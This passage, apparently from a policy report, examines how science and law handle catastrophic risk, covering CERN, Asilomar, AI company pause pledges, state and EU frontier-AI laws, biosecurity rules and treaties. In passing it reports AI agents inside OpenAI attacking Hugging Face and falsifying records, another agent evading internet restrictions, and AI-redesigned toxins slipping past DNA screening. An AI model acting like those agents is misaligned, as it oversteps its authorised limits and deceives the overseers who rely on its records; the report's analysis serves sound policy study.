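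A judge can use these tests to decide how far to trust an assessment, but not to estimate how likely a disaster is. By Johnson's account, CERN does badly on the first test, yet its conclusion seems to have been correct. A judge who stopped every project that failed such a test would stop a great deal of advanced research, because the people who understand it best are usually the ones doing it. The tests would be more useful as grounds for ordering an outside review than for banning an experiment.

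A lawsuit against an AI company would face fewer obstacles. American courts have jurisdiction over OpenAI, and Hugging Face suffered an actual break-in. But someone suing over a possible future catastrophe would still have to show a credible threat of harm.

### CERN's reviews of its own safety

Johnson recounts how CERN's argument about black holes changed several times. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make one. Two years later, two teams showed that the Large Hadron Collider might. A CERN group answered in 2003 that any black holes would evaporate immediately, but in 2004 a pioneer of the evaporation theory questioned it. CERN then commissioned the study by Giddings and Mangano, which also considers black holes that persist.

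The safety group that used this study in 2008 had five members, all from CERN's theory division. Mangano was one of them, and Giddings was expecting a visiting post there. Another member, John Ellis, later called the reviews a "foregone conclusion". CERN's chief scientific officer told *The New Yorker* that CERN officials had instructions to say the probability of disaster was zero rather than very small.

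None of this shows that CERN was wrong. Scientists should change an argument when someone finds a weakness in it, and Ellis meant that the evidence from cosmic rays settled the question each time. CERN's critics made mistakes too. Wilson contrasts CERN's assurances with a risk estimate by Martin Rees, but Ellis says Rees told him he had never made one. Still, an organisation that has decided in advance to say "zero" cannot be trusted to report a small risk.

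Wilson also cites the collider's 2008 breakdown and says four engineering reviews should have caught the mistake behind it. According to Johnson, the four reviews concerned a different accident, in 2007, when a badly designed magnet failed during a test. Both accidents show that excellent engineers can miss simple faults, but they provide little evidence about the risk from black holes.

### Asilomar

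Biologists have a better record of self-restraint. In the early 1970s, Paul Berg and other researchers in California learned to join DNA from different organisms. According to Sundaram, Berg and his colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to "voluntarily defer" certain experiments until they could discuss the dangers. No accident had happened, and Berg admitted that the delay would mean giving up some worthwhile research. As far as anyone can tell, scientists complied.

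In 1975 about 150 molecular biologists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. After three days they agreed to match each experiment's containment to its estimated danger, and to keep postponing the riskiest experiments. Their recommendations became the basis for regulation in the United States and, broadly, elsewhere.

Only a handful of lawyers and one bioethicist attended the Asilomar conference, and the agenda left out biological warfare and gene therapy. Critics have asked whether the scientists mainly wanted to head off stricter rules. The research turned out to be safer than many had feared, so although Asilomar shows that scientists will stop when asked, it doesn't show that stopping prevented a disaster.

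It also succeeded under favourable conditions. The field was small, its leaders knew one another, and most of them depended on public money. From 1976 the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, made safety guidelines a condition of its grants. Voluntary restraint therefore had to last only about two years before an outside body could enforce it. The call not to build mirror bacteria follows the same pattern, with the further advantage that few people stand to lose money by obeying it.

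### AI developers' promises

AI companies have far more to lose by waiting. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if it lacked adequate safeguards for them. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company dropped this pledge in February 2026. Under the new policy it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

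The change is defensible, because the world may be no safer if a careful company stops while careless ones continue. But the promise to pause now gives no protection in a close race, when companies have the strongest reasons to neglect safety.

Later that year companies did stop some of their work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company paused part of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. On 20 September another OpenAI agent got around restrictions on internet access during training, and the company announced a much wider pause on its most capable models. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reports that OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which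 had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

These decisions were expensive, which shows that voluntary restraint can be real. But OpenAI paused after incidents, whereas Berg's colleagues stopped before anything had gone wrong. Each company also decided for itself what to stop and when to resume, and its rivals were free to carry on.

Some developers say that acting alone is not enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for coordination across the industry and between countries. Such support does not prove that rules are needed, since leading companies might favour them partly because they hold back smaller competitors. But within days of Amodei's call, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and a voluntary agreement among rivals is unlikely to hold if one of the largest sees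 no reason to join.

### Politics

Governments could correct these failures, but politicians face pressures too. One is scope insensitivity, which Wiener describes as people's concern not growing in proportion to the number of victims. In an American study, researchers asked separate groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. People may have been expressing general support for wildlife rather than valuing a specific number of birds. But a politician who promises to prevent a billion deaths may likewise win few more votes than one who promises to prevent a million.

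Short terms of office make matters worse. If a severe pandemic has a 1 per cent chance each year, the chance that none occurs in a four-year term is about 96 per cent, so a minister who cuts the budget for preparing against one will probably look prudent. In 2009 the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that American voters rewarded spending on relief after disasters but not spending on preparation, although a dollar of preparation saved about $15 of later damage. Safety rules also impose costs on an industry that can organise against them, while their benefits, as Beckstead and Ord note, are spread across many people and mostly invisible.

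Rivalry between states can stop a government from being careful even when it wants to be. Suppose two states are developing the same dangerous technology. The state that gets ahead gains 10, and the other loses 10. Each state that races also adds 6 to the expected harm that both suffer.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −16, B: 4 |
| A races | A: 4, B: −16 | A: −12, B: −12 |

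A and B each do better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and end up with −12, although both would prefer 0. An agreement that each could verify would make them better off. But if racing added 11 to the harm instead of 6, each state would do better by holding back even without an agreement. Convincing rivals that a danger is real can therefore achieve some of what a treaty would.

### The black ball

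Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" of 2019, which Sundaram summarises, describes a danger that would overwhelm all of these controls at once. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful but not catastrophic). A black ball is a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". One kind would give very many people the power to kill on a huge scale, as if anyone could build a nuclear bomb from household materials.

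Suppose only 1 person in 10 million would ever use such a weapon. If a million people could make it, the chance that at least one would use it is about 10 per cent, and if 100 million could, someone almost certainly would. Lawsuits and fines would not deter someone willing to die, and a promise by 99.9 per cent of scientists would not bind the rest.

Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball mainly by luck. The world lacks preventive policing and effective global government, and people have very different motives, so he considers much stronger surveillance and a global authority able to act decisively. He admits these measures might not be desirable overall. They could also create permanent oppression, which is itself an existential harm.

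Sundaram objects that this treats governance as a choice between leaving science alone and controlling it from above, when training, funding and professional norms also influence what scientists decide to build. The objection is strong before a discovery, when a few experts may be able to avoid it, as with mirror bacteria, but weak afterwards if anybody can follow the instructions. Nobody knows whether any discovery will be both catastrophic and that easy to use, though engineered pathogens could be if making them ever required little skill.

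### Which failures require an existential harm

Most of these failures already occur with a global catastrophe from which humanity would recover.

| Failure | Global catastrophic harm | Existential harm |
|---|---|---|
| Most of the benefit of safety goes to other countries | Yes | Yes |
| Future people cannot pay for protection | Partly, since they would inherit the damage | Yes, and most of the loss may be theirs |
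| The loss is larger than the firm's assets | Yes | Yes |
| Nobody is left to sue or claim insurance | No | Yes, if humanity dies out |
| The first failure comes too late to learn from | No, but the lesson costs millions of lives | Yes |
| Courts reject fears they consider speculative | Yes | Yes |
| Experts judge the safety of their own work | Yes | Yes |
| Voters, short terms and rivalry discourage prevention | Yes | Yes |

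A government can therefore justify new rules without believing that extinction is likely or that future lives count. But the rules may need to differ for global and existential catastrophes. Better insurance, compensation funds and public inquiries could reduce the damage from a global catastrophe and help prevent the next one. Only measures that take effect beforehand would help against an existential catastrophe.

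## Writing catastrophic risk into national and EU law

To act before a catastrophe, a government has to decide who assesses the risk, how large a possible harm must be to trigger a rule, what laboratories and companies must then do, who checks on them, and how to update the rules as the technology changes. Lawmakers in the United States, Britain and the European Union have made different choices, and most of their new law on catastrophic risk concerns AI.

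### Assessing the risk

Under the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, the US Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA, the federal disaster agency, must report to Congress every ten years. The report must include expert estimates of the combined global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years, with separate figures for likelihood and consequences. It must also list every potential threat, however unlikely.

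Officials must also update the federal disaster plans to include a strategy for meeting civilians' basic needs. They must assume that a catastrophe has destroyed much of the country's infrastructure and left state and local governments largely unable to function, and that the armed forces cannot help. FEMA must then test the strategy in an exercise. But the Act gives the Secretary no new authority except to coordinate the assessments and reports, so nobody can use it to stop an experiment or inspect a company.

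The first report was due in December 2023. The Department of Homeland Security commissioned the assessment from RAND, which published it as *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) in October 2024. The assessment reviewed unclassified research on six hazards.

| Hazard | Likelihood | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Supervolcanoes | A supereruption about every 15,000 years | Clear evidence that they happen, but an incomplete record |
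| Asteroids and comets | An object 3 km across about every 10 million years | Geological records and astronomical observations |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80 per cent | Direct effects well understood, indirect ones less so |
| Climate change | Under 1 per cent for warming of more than 4°C | Good for the near term, weaker for later decades |
| Severe pandemics | Natural ones becoming more likely | Little evidence on laboratory accidents or engineered pathogens |
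| AI | "Deeply uncertain" | Very little data or rigorous modelling |

Willis and colleagues concluded that overall global catastrophic risk has been rising and will probably keep rising over the next decade because of human activity. They expected the risk from asteroids and supervolcanoes to stay level or fall. They could not say with any confidence how much the risk from AI would change.

Nanotechnology is missing from the table. The Act refers to "emerging technologies" in general, and Willis and colleagues narrowed this to AI and synthetic biology. That was sensible given their limited time and how little progress anyone has made towards molecular manufacturing. But Congress asked for a comprehensive list, so it would have been better to include a short entry explaining why nanotechnology is a low priority.

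More seriously, their summary of findings contains no combined 30-year estimate, although some parts of it are easy to calculate. At the rates in the table, the chance of a supereruption in 30 years is about 0.2 per cent, and the chance of a 3 km impact is about 3 in a million. Willis and colleagues decided not to centre the assessment on probabilities because the evidence on several hazards is so thin, and because a single scale would hide how differently the hazards arise. They instead described how each catastrophe would unfold and where people could intervene.

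This is useful for finding remedies, but less useful to a legislator who has to divide money between them. It gives planners almost nothing on AI, for which Willis and colleagues marked response and recovery as "not applicable" because of the uncertainty about what might happen. They advise governments to write plans where the evidence is adequate and to fund research where it is not. Governments following that advice would fund research on engineered pandemics and AI before writing detailed plans for them.

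The future of FEMA, the agency that has to carry out the Act, has since been uncertain. In January 2025 President Trump called for FEMA to be dissolved in its current form, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The FEMA Act of 2025* (2026), and a council he set up to review the agency approved its final report in May 2026. A national emergency exercise began in April 2026, but Legis1 (2026) reports that the federal government has no formal system for tracking the lessons of such exercises.

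### Britain's risk register

The British government assigns probabilities to dangers in a public National Risk Register. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK Government, 2026) explains how officials score 95 risks and scenarios from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact. Likelihood means the chance of the event in the next five years for accidents and natural hazards, but in the next two years for attacks, because the threat of attack changes faster.

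The lowest likelihood score covers everything below 0.2 per cent, so a danger just under that line gets the same score as one a million times less likely. A natural hazard with a 0.2 per cent chance every five years has about a 4 per cent chance of happening in a century, and an attack with the same chance every two years has about a 10 per cent chance.

The register also leaves out the worst outcomes, because officials describe the worst plausible case for each risk after excluding "highly unlikely extremes". In the pandemic scenario, up to half the population falls ill, and the likelihood is 5 to 25 per cent. An engineered disease that killed most of the country would be excluded as too extreme. Even if officials included it, the impact scale would not show how bad it was, since in the 2023 edition anything that killed more than 1,000 people in Britain got the top score. AI has no score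 of its own because the government classes it as a "chronic" risk, meaning one that does harm gradually, and analyses it separately.

These choices suit the register's purpose, which is to help hospitals, councils and businesses prepare for consequences that many emergencies share. A hospital that can cope with a natural pandemic is also better prepared for an engineered one. But the register doesn't help ministers decide how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe that no hospital could cope with.

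### What counts as catastrophic in AI law

A law that imposes duties on companies needs to let them tell in advance when those duties apply. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that one of the most powerful AI models will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage.

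According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the harm must also result from a model helping someone make a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. The definition excludes harm from information that is already public and from lawful activity by the federal government.

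New York's legislature originally passed its RAISE Act with a threshold of 100 people. An earlier version of California's bill also used 100, according to a California Assembly analysis. New York has since amended its act, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the definitions in all three states as virtually identical. The current threshold of more than 50 people is a political compromise and does not mark a point at which the effect on society changes.

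The EU's AI Act sets no death threshold for "systemic risk". It defines the term as a risk from the most capable general-purpose models that could significantly affect the EU market, through the models' reach or through foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread widely as other companies build on the models. A code of practice published in July 2025 lists four such risks that signatories must always consider: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by signing the code or in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused.

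California's figures are far lower than those in the academic definition. Bostrom and Cirkovic considered 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage enough for a global catastrophe, which is 200,000 times SB 53's figure for deaths and 10,000 times its figure for damage. A plane crash can exceed SB 53's figure of 50 deaths without threatening civilisation.

The gap matters less than it seems, because 50 deaths is a minimum. A developer that assesses whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon has to consider an attack that kills millions as well as one that kills 60. The routes to harm in the definition are also the ones most likely to lead to a global catastrophe. The laws therefore cover both catastrophes and smaller harms with the same causes.

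It makes sense to include precursors, because companies can investigate an incident that kills 60 people and courts can punish those responsible. But it is hard to infer the risk of a catastrophe from the number of smaller incidents. Suppose that AI causes one incident a year with more than 50 deaths. If the frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths, an incident with 10 million deaths happens once in 200,000 years. If it falls in proportion to the square root of that number, one happens about every 450 years. Nobody could tell from a few years of incident reports which pattern is right, and a permanent loss of control over AI might have no smaller version.

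The word "material" creates another problem because none of the three state definitions gives a probability. A developer has to judge whether a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing 10 million people is material. The expected loss is 100 deaths, twice the number in the statute, but a company's lawyers could reasonably argue that such a small chance is not material. Germany's constitutional court avoided this problem in the collider case by holding that the necessary probability falls as the possible harm grows. American legislators could write the same principle into the definition.

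The "single incident" requirement excludes the slow, accumulating disruption that Kasirzadeh describes. The list of routes also excludes accidents caused by dependence on a shared system, such as a CrowdStrike-style failure of an AI model that many hospitals use, because these accidents involve no weapon, crime or escape.

### Duties and checks

All three state laws apply mainly to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue whose models took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train, a tenth of the states' threshold.

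| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 | No, but the code calls for outside testing in many cases |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
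| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |

The central duty in California is to publish a safety framework that explains how a company assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. Large developers must also send the state's emergency office a summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months (Mayer Brown, 2025). This addition was farsighted, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI, and a law that applied only to products on sale would not have covered them.

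It is less clear that California's rules on incidents covered that attack. A loss of control counts as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack caused neither. A company must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke such deception. Some of the agents worked on falsifying their records, and OpenAI was testing their hacking skills, not their honesty. A prosecutor might argue that this qualifies, but the company might respond that a few minor false entries are not enough. The law should clearly require companies to report an incident from which people can learn so much about loss of control.

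Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which the governor signed in July 2026, adds an independent audit requirement. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York has a comparable one. The act also gives employees confidential ways to report safety concerns and protects them from retaliation, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

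The obvious weakness of these laws is that companies could comply on paper only. Each company writes its own framework, and Particle News' *Illinois Passes Bill Requiring Annual Third‑Party Audits of Frontier AI* describes the auditor's job as verifying that the company meets its own safety commitments, so a company that promises little can pass easily. In California, a company can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

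The fines add little pressure. A company with $20 billion in yearly revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. The EU could fine the same company up to $600 million. New York's legislature first voted for fines of up to $10 million and $30 million, but the amended law lowered those limits to $1 million and $3 million.

### Dangerous biological research

Most American controls on biological research are conditions on federal grants, so whether they apply depends heavily on who pays for the work. The main exception is the Select Agent Program, which requires any laboratory, public or private, to register before it handles listed pathogens and toxins.

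In May 2024 the White House issued a single policy for dual-use research and for work that could make a pathogen more likely to cause a pandemic. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order requiring officials to replace it within 120 days. The order also paused federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until the new policy was ready, and ended it altogether in countries such as China and Iran. The term covers work that could make a disease agent more harmful or contagious, with serious consequences for society. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life-science grants for up to five years, a much heavier penalty for a university than $1 million is for a large AI company.

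The same order required officials to revise the rules on synthetic DNA within 90 days to make screening stricter. Under a 2024 framework, scientists who spent federal research money on DNA were to buy it only from companies that check customers and compare the requested sequences with known dangerous ones. Both deadlines passed in 2025 without a replacement, and for months researchers had to work out from a broad definition which experiments the pause covered.

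Screening needs to be close to universal, because an attacker will look for the seller with the weakest checks. In a test published in 2024, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 sent them. A condition on federal grants doesn't cover buyers who use private money. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would put duties on the sellers themselves, which is a better way to close this gap.

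### Nanomaterials

The law on nanotechnology deals with toxic materials. Since 2020, companies that register a chemical under REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, have had to provide separate safety data for its nanoscale forms. Cosmetics makers in the EU must label nanoscale ingredients. In the United States, a 2017 rule under the Toxic Substances Control Act made manufacturers report what they knew about the production, use and health effects of many nanoscale substances.

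These rules fit the danger they address. REACH registration generally starts at one tonne a year per company, a threshold that makes sense for particles but would not for self-replicating machines. Legislators have had little reason to regulate such machines, because nobody can build them. A government could keep watch cheaply by asking a scientific agency to report any demonstration of a replicator that can gather its own materials and energy.

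### Whether the rules lower the risk

There is very little direct evidence that any of these laws makes a catastrophe less likely. California's law has been in force for less than a year, and the state's first public summary of incident reports is not due until 2027. Also, if a catastrophe has never happened, the historical record can't show that it has become less likely.

Experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10 per cent or more in 18 of 24 areas of AI risk if current trends continue. They expected practical safety measures to make harms less severe, but still put the chance of catastrophe above 10 per cent for several dangers, including weapons and cyberattacks. Catastrophe here could mean more than a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion. The financial threshold is much easier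 to meet, so the survey does not show that these experts expect mass death. It measured their beliefs about safety measures in general, not the effect of any law.

Better evidence on audits comes from a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo and colleagues reported in 2013. Under the usual system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and auditors regularly reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. False reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent, and these plants cut their pollution.

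This suggests that audits can change what companies do, but that it matters greatly who hires the auditor. In Illinois, the developer hires its own auditor. Regulators could copy the Gujarat reforms by assigning auditors to developers and repeating some of the auditors' tests. They would also need auditors who understand advanced AI, and many people with that expertise already work for the developers.

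Screening of DNA orders has also improved after testing. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported that AI could redesign toxic proteins so that the screening software missed many of them. After its makers updated it, the software caught about 97 per cent of the redesigned versions most likely to work, though a determined attacker needs only one order to get through.

### Costs to innovation

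Critics of the AI laws worry about their cost. Trade groups opposed the Illinois bill over liability, unclear standards and its effect on open-source work, in which developers publish models for anyone to use and modify. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe an emerging "patchwork" of state rules. A start-up that had to comply with fifty different safety laws would spend money on lawyers instead of engineers.

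So far this objection is weak for the laws on catastrophic risk. Most of the duties apply only to companies with at least $500 million in revenue, so start-ups are exempt from them, and OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill. The three definitions match so closely that Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the laws "essentially a national framework". The support of large companies also suggests that the laws require little beyond what those companies already do, which limits both the burden and the benefit.

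A pause can do much more harm in biology, where it stops the research itself. If officials define dangerous work too broadly, they may delay vaccines and basic studies of diseases such as tuberculosis. The 2025 order made such delays more likely by stopping the work before officials had decided exactly what was dangerous.

### Dangers the thresholds miss

Any fixed threshold leaves some models out. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill by the senator who later wrote SB 53. He argued that rules based on a model's size and cost could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

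Biological models support his point. Evo 2, a leading model trained on DNA, required about 2 × 10²⁴ calculations to train. That is a fiftieth of the American threshold and a fifth of the European one, although such models may be more useful than a general chatbot for designing a virus. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so models below the thresholds will eventually do what only those above them can do today. The amount of computing is still a convenient first test, because a company knows it before training ends. Legislators could add a second test based on what a model can do, which would cover a small biological model that could help design a dangerous pathogen.

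Lists of pathogens also miss newly designed organisms, and rules about making existing disease agents more dangerous do not easily cover a mirror bacterium built from scratch. A short provision banning the creation of mirror life would be simpler than broadening the older definitions to include it.

How quickly officials can correct such gaps varies widely. The European Commission can change its computing threshold without a new act of parliament, and can designate a model below it as a systemic risk. California's Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can change them. The next assessment under the 2022 Act is not due until December 2033.

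## Writing international rules

A government can't inspect a laboratory abroad, but a virus that escapes from one could arrive within days. Researchers can also move dangerous work to countries that allow it. Wilson recalls that the physicist Richard Seed threatened to clone a human being in Mexico or Japan if the United States banned human cloning. Governments may avoid strict rules because they fear that their companies or armies will fall behind those of less cautious countries.

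### When one country is enough

Countries can reduce some risks without a treaty. The Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017), a report funded by Finland's foreign ministry, points out that one powerful country might be able to deflect an asteroid, whereas preventing nuclear war takes cooperation from most or all nations. One country can develop a vaccine or stock a refuge without anyone's permission. An escaped virus is harder to deal with, because one careless country can start a pandemic however careful the others are.

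Even so, a treaty can be useful before every country joins. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 countries have laboratories that could start a pandemic, and each adds 0.05 percentage points to a total yearly risk of about 1 per cent. If 19 of them cut their risk by 90 per cent, the total falls to about 0.15 per cent. But if half of the work in those 19 countries moves to the one that stayed out, the total falls only to about 0.57 per cent. A partial treaty therefore needs a way to stop work from moving, such as a ban on funding the work abroad or exporting equipment for it.

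International rules on mirror bacteria might fail even if 19 out of 20 countries followed them, since creating the bacteria even once could be irreversible. An agreement between the United States and China might be enough for the most advanced AI for now, because their companies build most of the leading models.

A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, so any state can stay out and still enjoy the benefits. The Global Priorities Project cites the Montreal Protocol, which came into force in 1989 to protect the ozone layer, as evidence that states sometimes cooperate anyway. Nearly every state has ratified it, and scientists expect the ozone layer to recover by the middle of this century. But the protocol had unusual advantages. Few companies made the harmful chemicals, those companies could develop substitutes, and members restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

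### The treaties Wilson examined

| Treaty | What it covers | Gap Wilson found | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | Bans developing, making and keeping biological weapons | Allows risky peaceful research; no inspections; 165 parties | 189 parties, but still no inspection body |
| Convention on Biological Diversity | Conservation, including control of risks from modified organisms | Names no safety measures; no enforcement; United States absent | United States still absent |
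| Cartagena Protocol | Mainly trade in modified organisms | Each state decides which risks are acceptable; United States absent | Rules on liability in force since 2018; United States still absent |

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 permits work on dangerous microbes for peaceful purposes. The bird flu experiments of 2011 had a peaceful purpose, so the convention did not prohibit them, however serious an escape might have been. In 2006 and 2011 the parties called on one another to improve laboratory safety, but Wilson notes that neither call was binding.

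The convention's other weakness is that nobody checks whether states obey it. The Soviet Union helped to found it and then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme. Negotiators spent seven years on an inspection system, until the United States withdrew its support in 2001. The Bush administration argued that inspections would fail, harm research on defences and burden companies. The Obama administration also opposed the plan, because a state could easily make a weapons programme look legitimate.

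*The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, a survey by Catherine Rhodes and Luke Kemp, compares the biological weapons convention with the chemical weapons treaty, which has its own organisation with about 500 staff, inspectors and a yearly budget of around €70 million. The biological convention had three staff when Rhodes and Kemp wrote in 2019, and its members have since added one more.

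Talks on verification resumed after the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group in 2022 to strengthen it. In September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. But *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (Prior, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the convention still had no independent inspection body. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (Khotcholava, 2026) argues that new measures must also cover threats involving AI and attacks on farming and equipment.

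The Convention on Biological Diversity comes closer to regulating laboratory accidents, because it requires states to "regulate, manage or control" the risks of using and releasing modified organisms. Wilson argues convincingly that this includes a deadly virus in a laboratory. But the convention does not require governments to train staff, inspect laboratories or take any other specific measure.

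The Cartagena Protocol, which supplements that convention, is more detailed but mostly about trade. A state must notify its neighbours if a modified virus escapes and may cross a border, but the warning may come too late. Wilson reads nearly all of the protocol as limited to activities that cross borders. This seems too narrow, because Article 2 requires states to ensure that any modified organism is developed and handled in a way that prevents or reduces risks. But it does not specify how, so he is right that the protocol offers little practical protection. The liability rules that took effect in 2018 mainly concern damage that has already happened.

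Wilson also looked for a worldwide ban on inheritable changes to human genes and found only a European one, which 29 countries had joined. It did not apply in China, where He Jiankui later edited the genes of twin girls.

Rhodes and Kemp found similarly uneven governance of other catastrophic risks. Treaties covered nuclear weapons and climate change, though usually without adequate enforcement, while the most dangerous uses of AI had almost no international rules. The risk from asteroids was better managed, because space agencies shared their observations and planned together how to deflect one. No central body had the power to coordinate the response to global catastrophic risks or to look for new ones.

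### Precaution in treaty language

Wilson would build a new treaty on the precautionary principle, and he distinguishes three ways in which treaties use it.

- Negative precaution stops governments from using uncertainty as an excuse. Under the UN climate convention, for example, governments should not delay measures against climate change merely because some of the science is unsettled. This does not oblige a government to do anything.
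- Exception-type precaution lets a government break another rule. World Trade Organization members normally need scientific evidence to restrict imports on health grounds, but they may impose temporary restrictions when the evidence is insufficient.
- Affirmative precaution tells governments to act. When members of the convention on trade in endangered species are uncertain about a species, they must decide in the interest of its conservation. They cannot remove a highly endangered species from protection in one step, but must first move it to a less strict list and monitor it.

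Suppose a laboratory plans to make a bird flu virus more contagious, and nobody knows how likely the virus is to escape. Under negative precaution, the government could not cite the uncertainty as a reason for doing nothing, but it could still cite the cost. Under exception-type precaution, other countries could refuse to import the virus, which would hardly help if it escaped. Only affirmative precaution would require the government to impose safeguards.

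Wilson therefore prefers binding, affirmative precaution. His example is weaker than he suggests, because the rule about uncertain species comes from a 1994 resolution by the members of the endangered species convention, not from the convention itself. States may be more willing to accept strict precaution in guidelines they can revise than in a treaty. The trade rule requires a government using it to look for better evidence and review its restriction within a reasonable time. That requirement is worth copying, because without it a precaution could outlast the doubts that justified it.

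### Wilson's model treaty

Wilson's treaty has seven parts:

1. Precaution. When the evidence gives "reasonable grounds for concern", states must restrict a technology, and its developers must then answer the concern. If nobody can estimate the probability, states must still take affordable steps against the worst case, an idea he takes from Sunstein. They might, for instance, require a fail-safe in any superintelligent AI that controls weapons.
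2. An expert body. Scientists, lawyers, officials and representatives of the public would set safety rules, issue permits and ban some technologies outright.
3. Review. Either each country would create a "science court", or citizens could bring cases to a new international court. For some activities, the developer would have to prove that the risk was acceptable.
4. Public participation. The expert body would consult the public before major decisions that were not urgent, and states and companies would have to report on safety.
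5. Duties on scientists. Researchers would train in the risks of their field and belong to a professional body, as American lawyers do, with a duty to report serious misconduct by colleagues. The rules would apply equally to public and private work.
6. Laboratory safeguards. Dangerous laboratories would register, open their records to inspectors and meet binding standards. Machines that make DNA would carry electronic locators and refuse to produce dangerous sequences.
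7. Oversight of publication. A committee could require scientists to remove dangerous details from a paper but not to withhold the whole paper.

The laboratory safeguards are the most convincing part, because they address kinds of accidents that have already happened and don't require an estimate of the chance of extinction. Holding private research to the same standards would also close a gap in the American rules, most of which apply only to federally funded research.

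The expert body is more of a problem. Wilson models its relationship with governments on the Montreal Protocol, under which a two-thirds vote can tighten limits on a chemical for every member. But that procedure applies only to chemicals the protocol already covers. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. Under Wilson's plan, a majority could extend the treaty to a new technology and bind the states that voted against it, which would give a country with a large AI industry a strong reason not to join.

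Wilson wants judges to consider minority scientific opinions even if no one can test them. This would help dissenters who are right, but it would also let in the kind of unrefuted predictions of disaster that Germany's constitutional court refused to act on in the collider case. Courts could reduce this problem by requiring dissenters to describe a coherent mechanism, as the German judges did.

Publication oversight would often come too late. Scientists discuss results at conferences and post drafts online long before a journal accepts them, so a committee would need to review the most dangerous experiments before they start.

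### One treaty or several

Wilson prefers one treaty because he expects the technologies to merge. A single treaty would also give the public one place to debate them, and states could extend it to new dangers without starting again. Wilson and Baum mention "treaty fatigue", noting that some poorer countries lack the staff to administer the treaties they already have.

A single treaty covering all three technologies would require inspectors to look for very different things. A biological treaty concerns laboratories, pathogens and DNA orders, while an AI treaty would concern computer chips, data centres and software tests. There is nothing yet to inspect in molecular manufacturing. Under a single treaty, a dispute about one technology could also delay rules for the others.

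The history of weapons treaties supports negotiating separately. Diplomats discussed chemical and biological weapons together until around 1970, when they separated the two. They soon agreed on the biological ban, but the chemical one took until 1993. To agree quickly, they left inspections out of the biological convention, though the later chemical treaty included them. Separate negotiations let states agree on what they can, but states may never return to the parts they left out.

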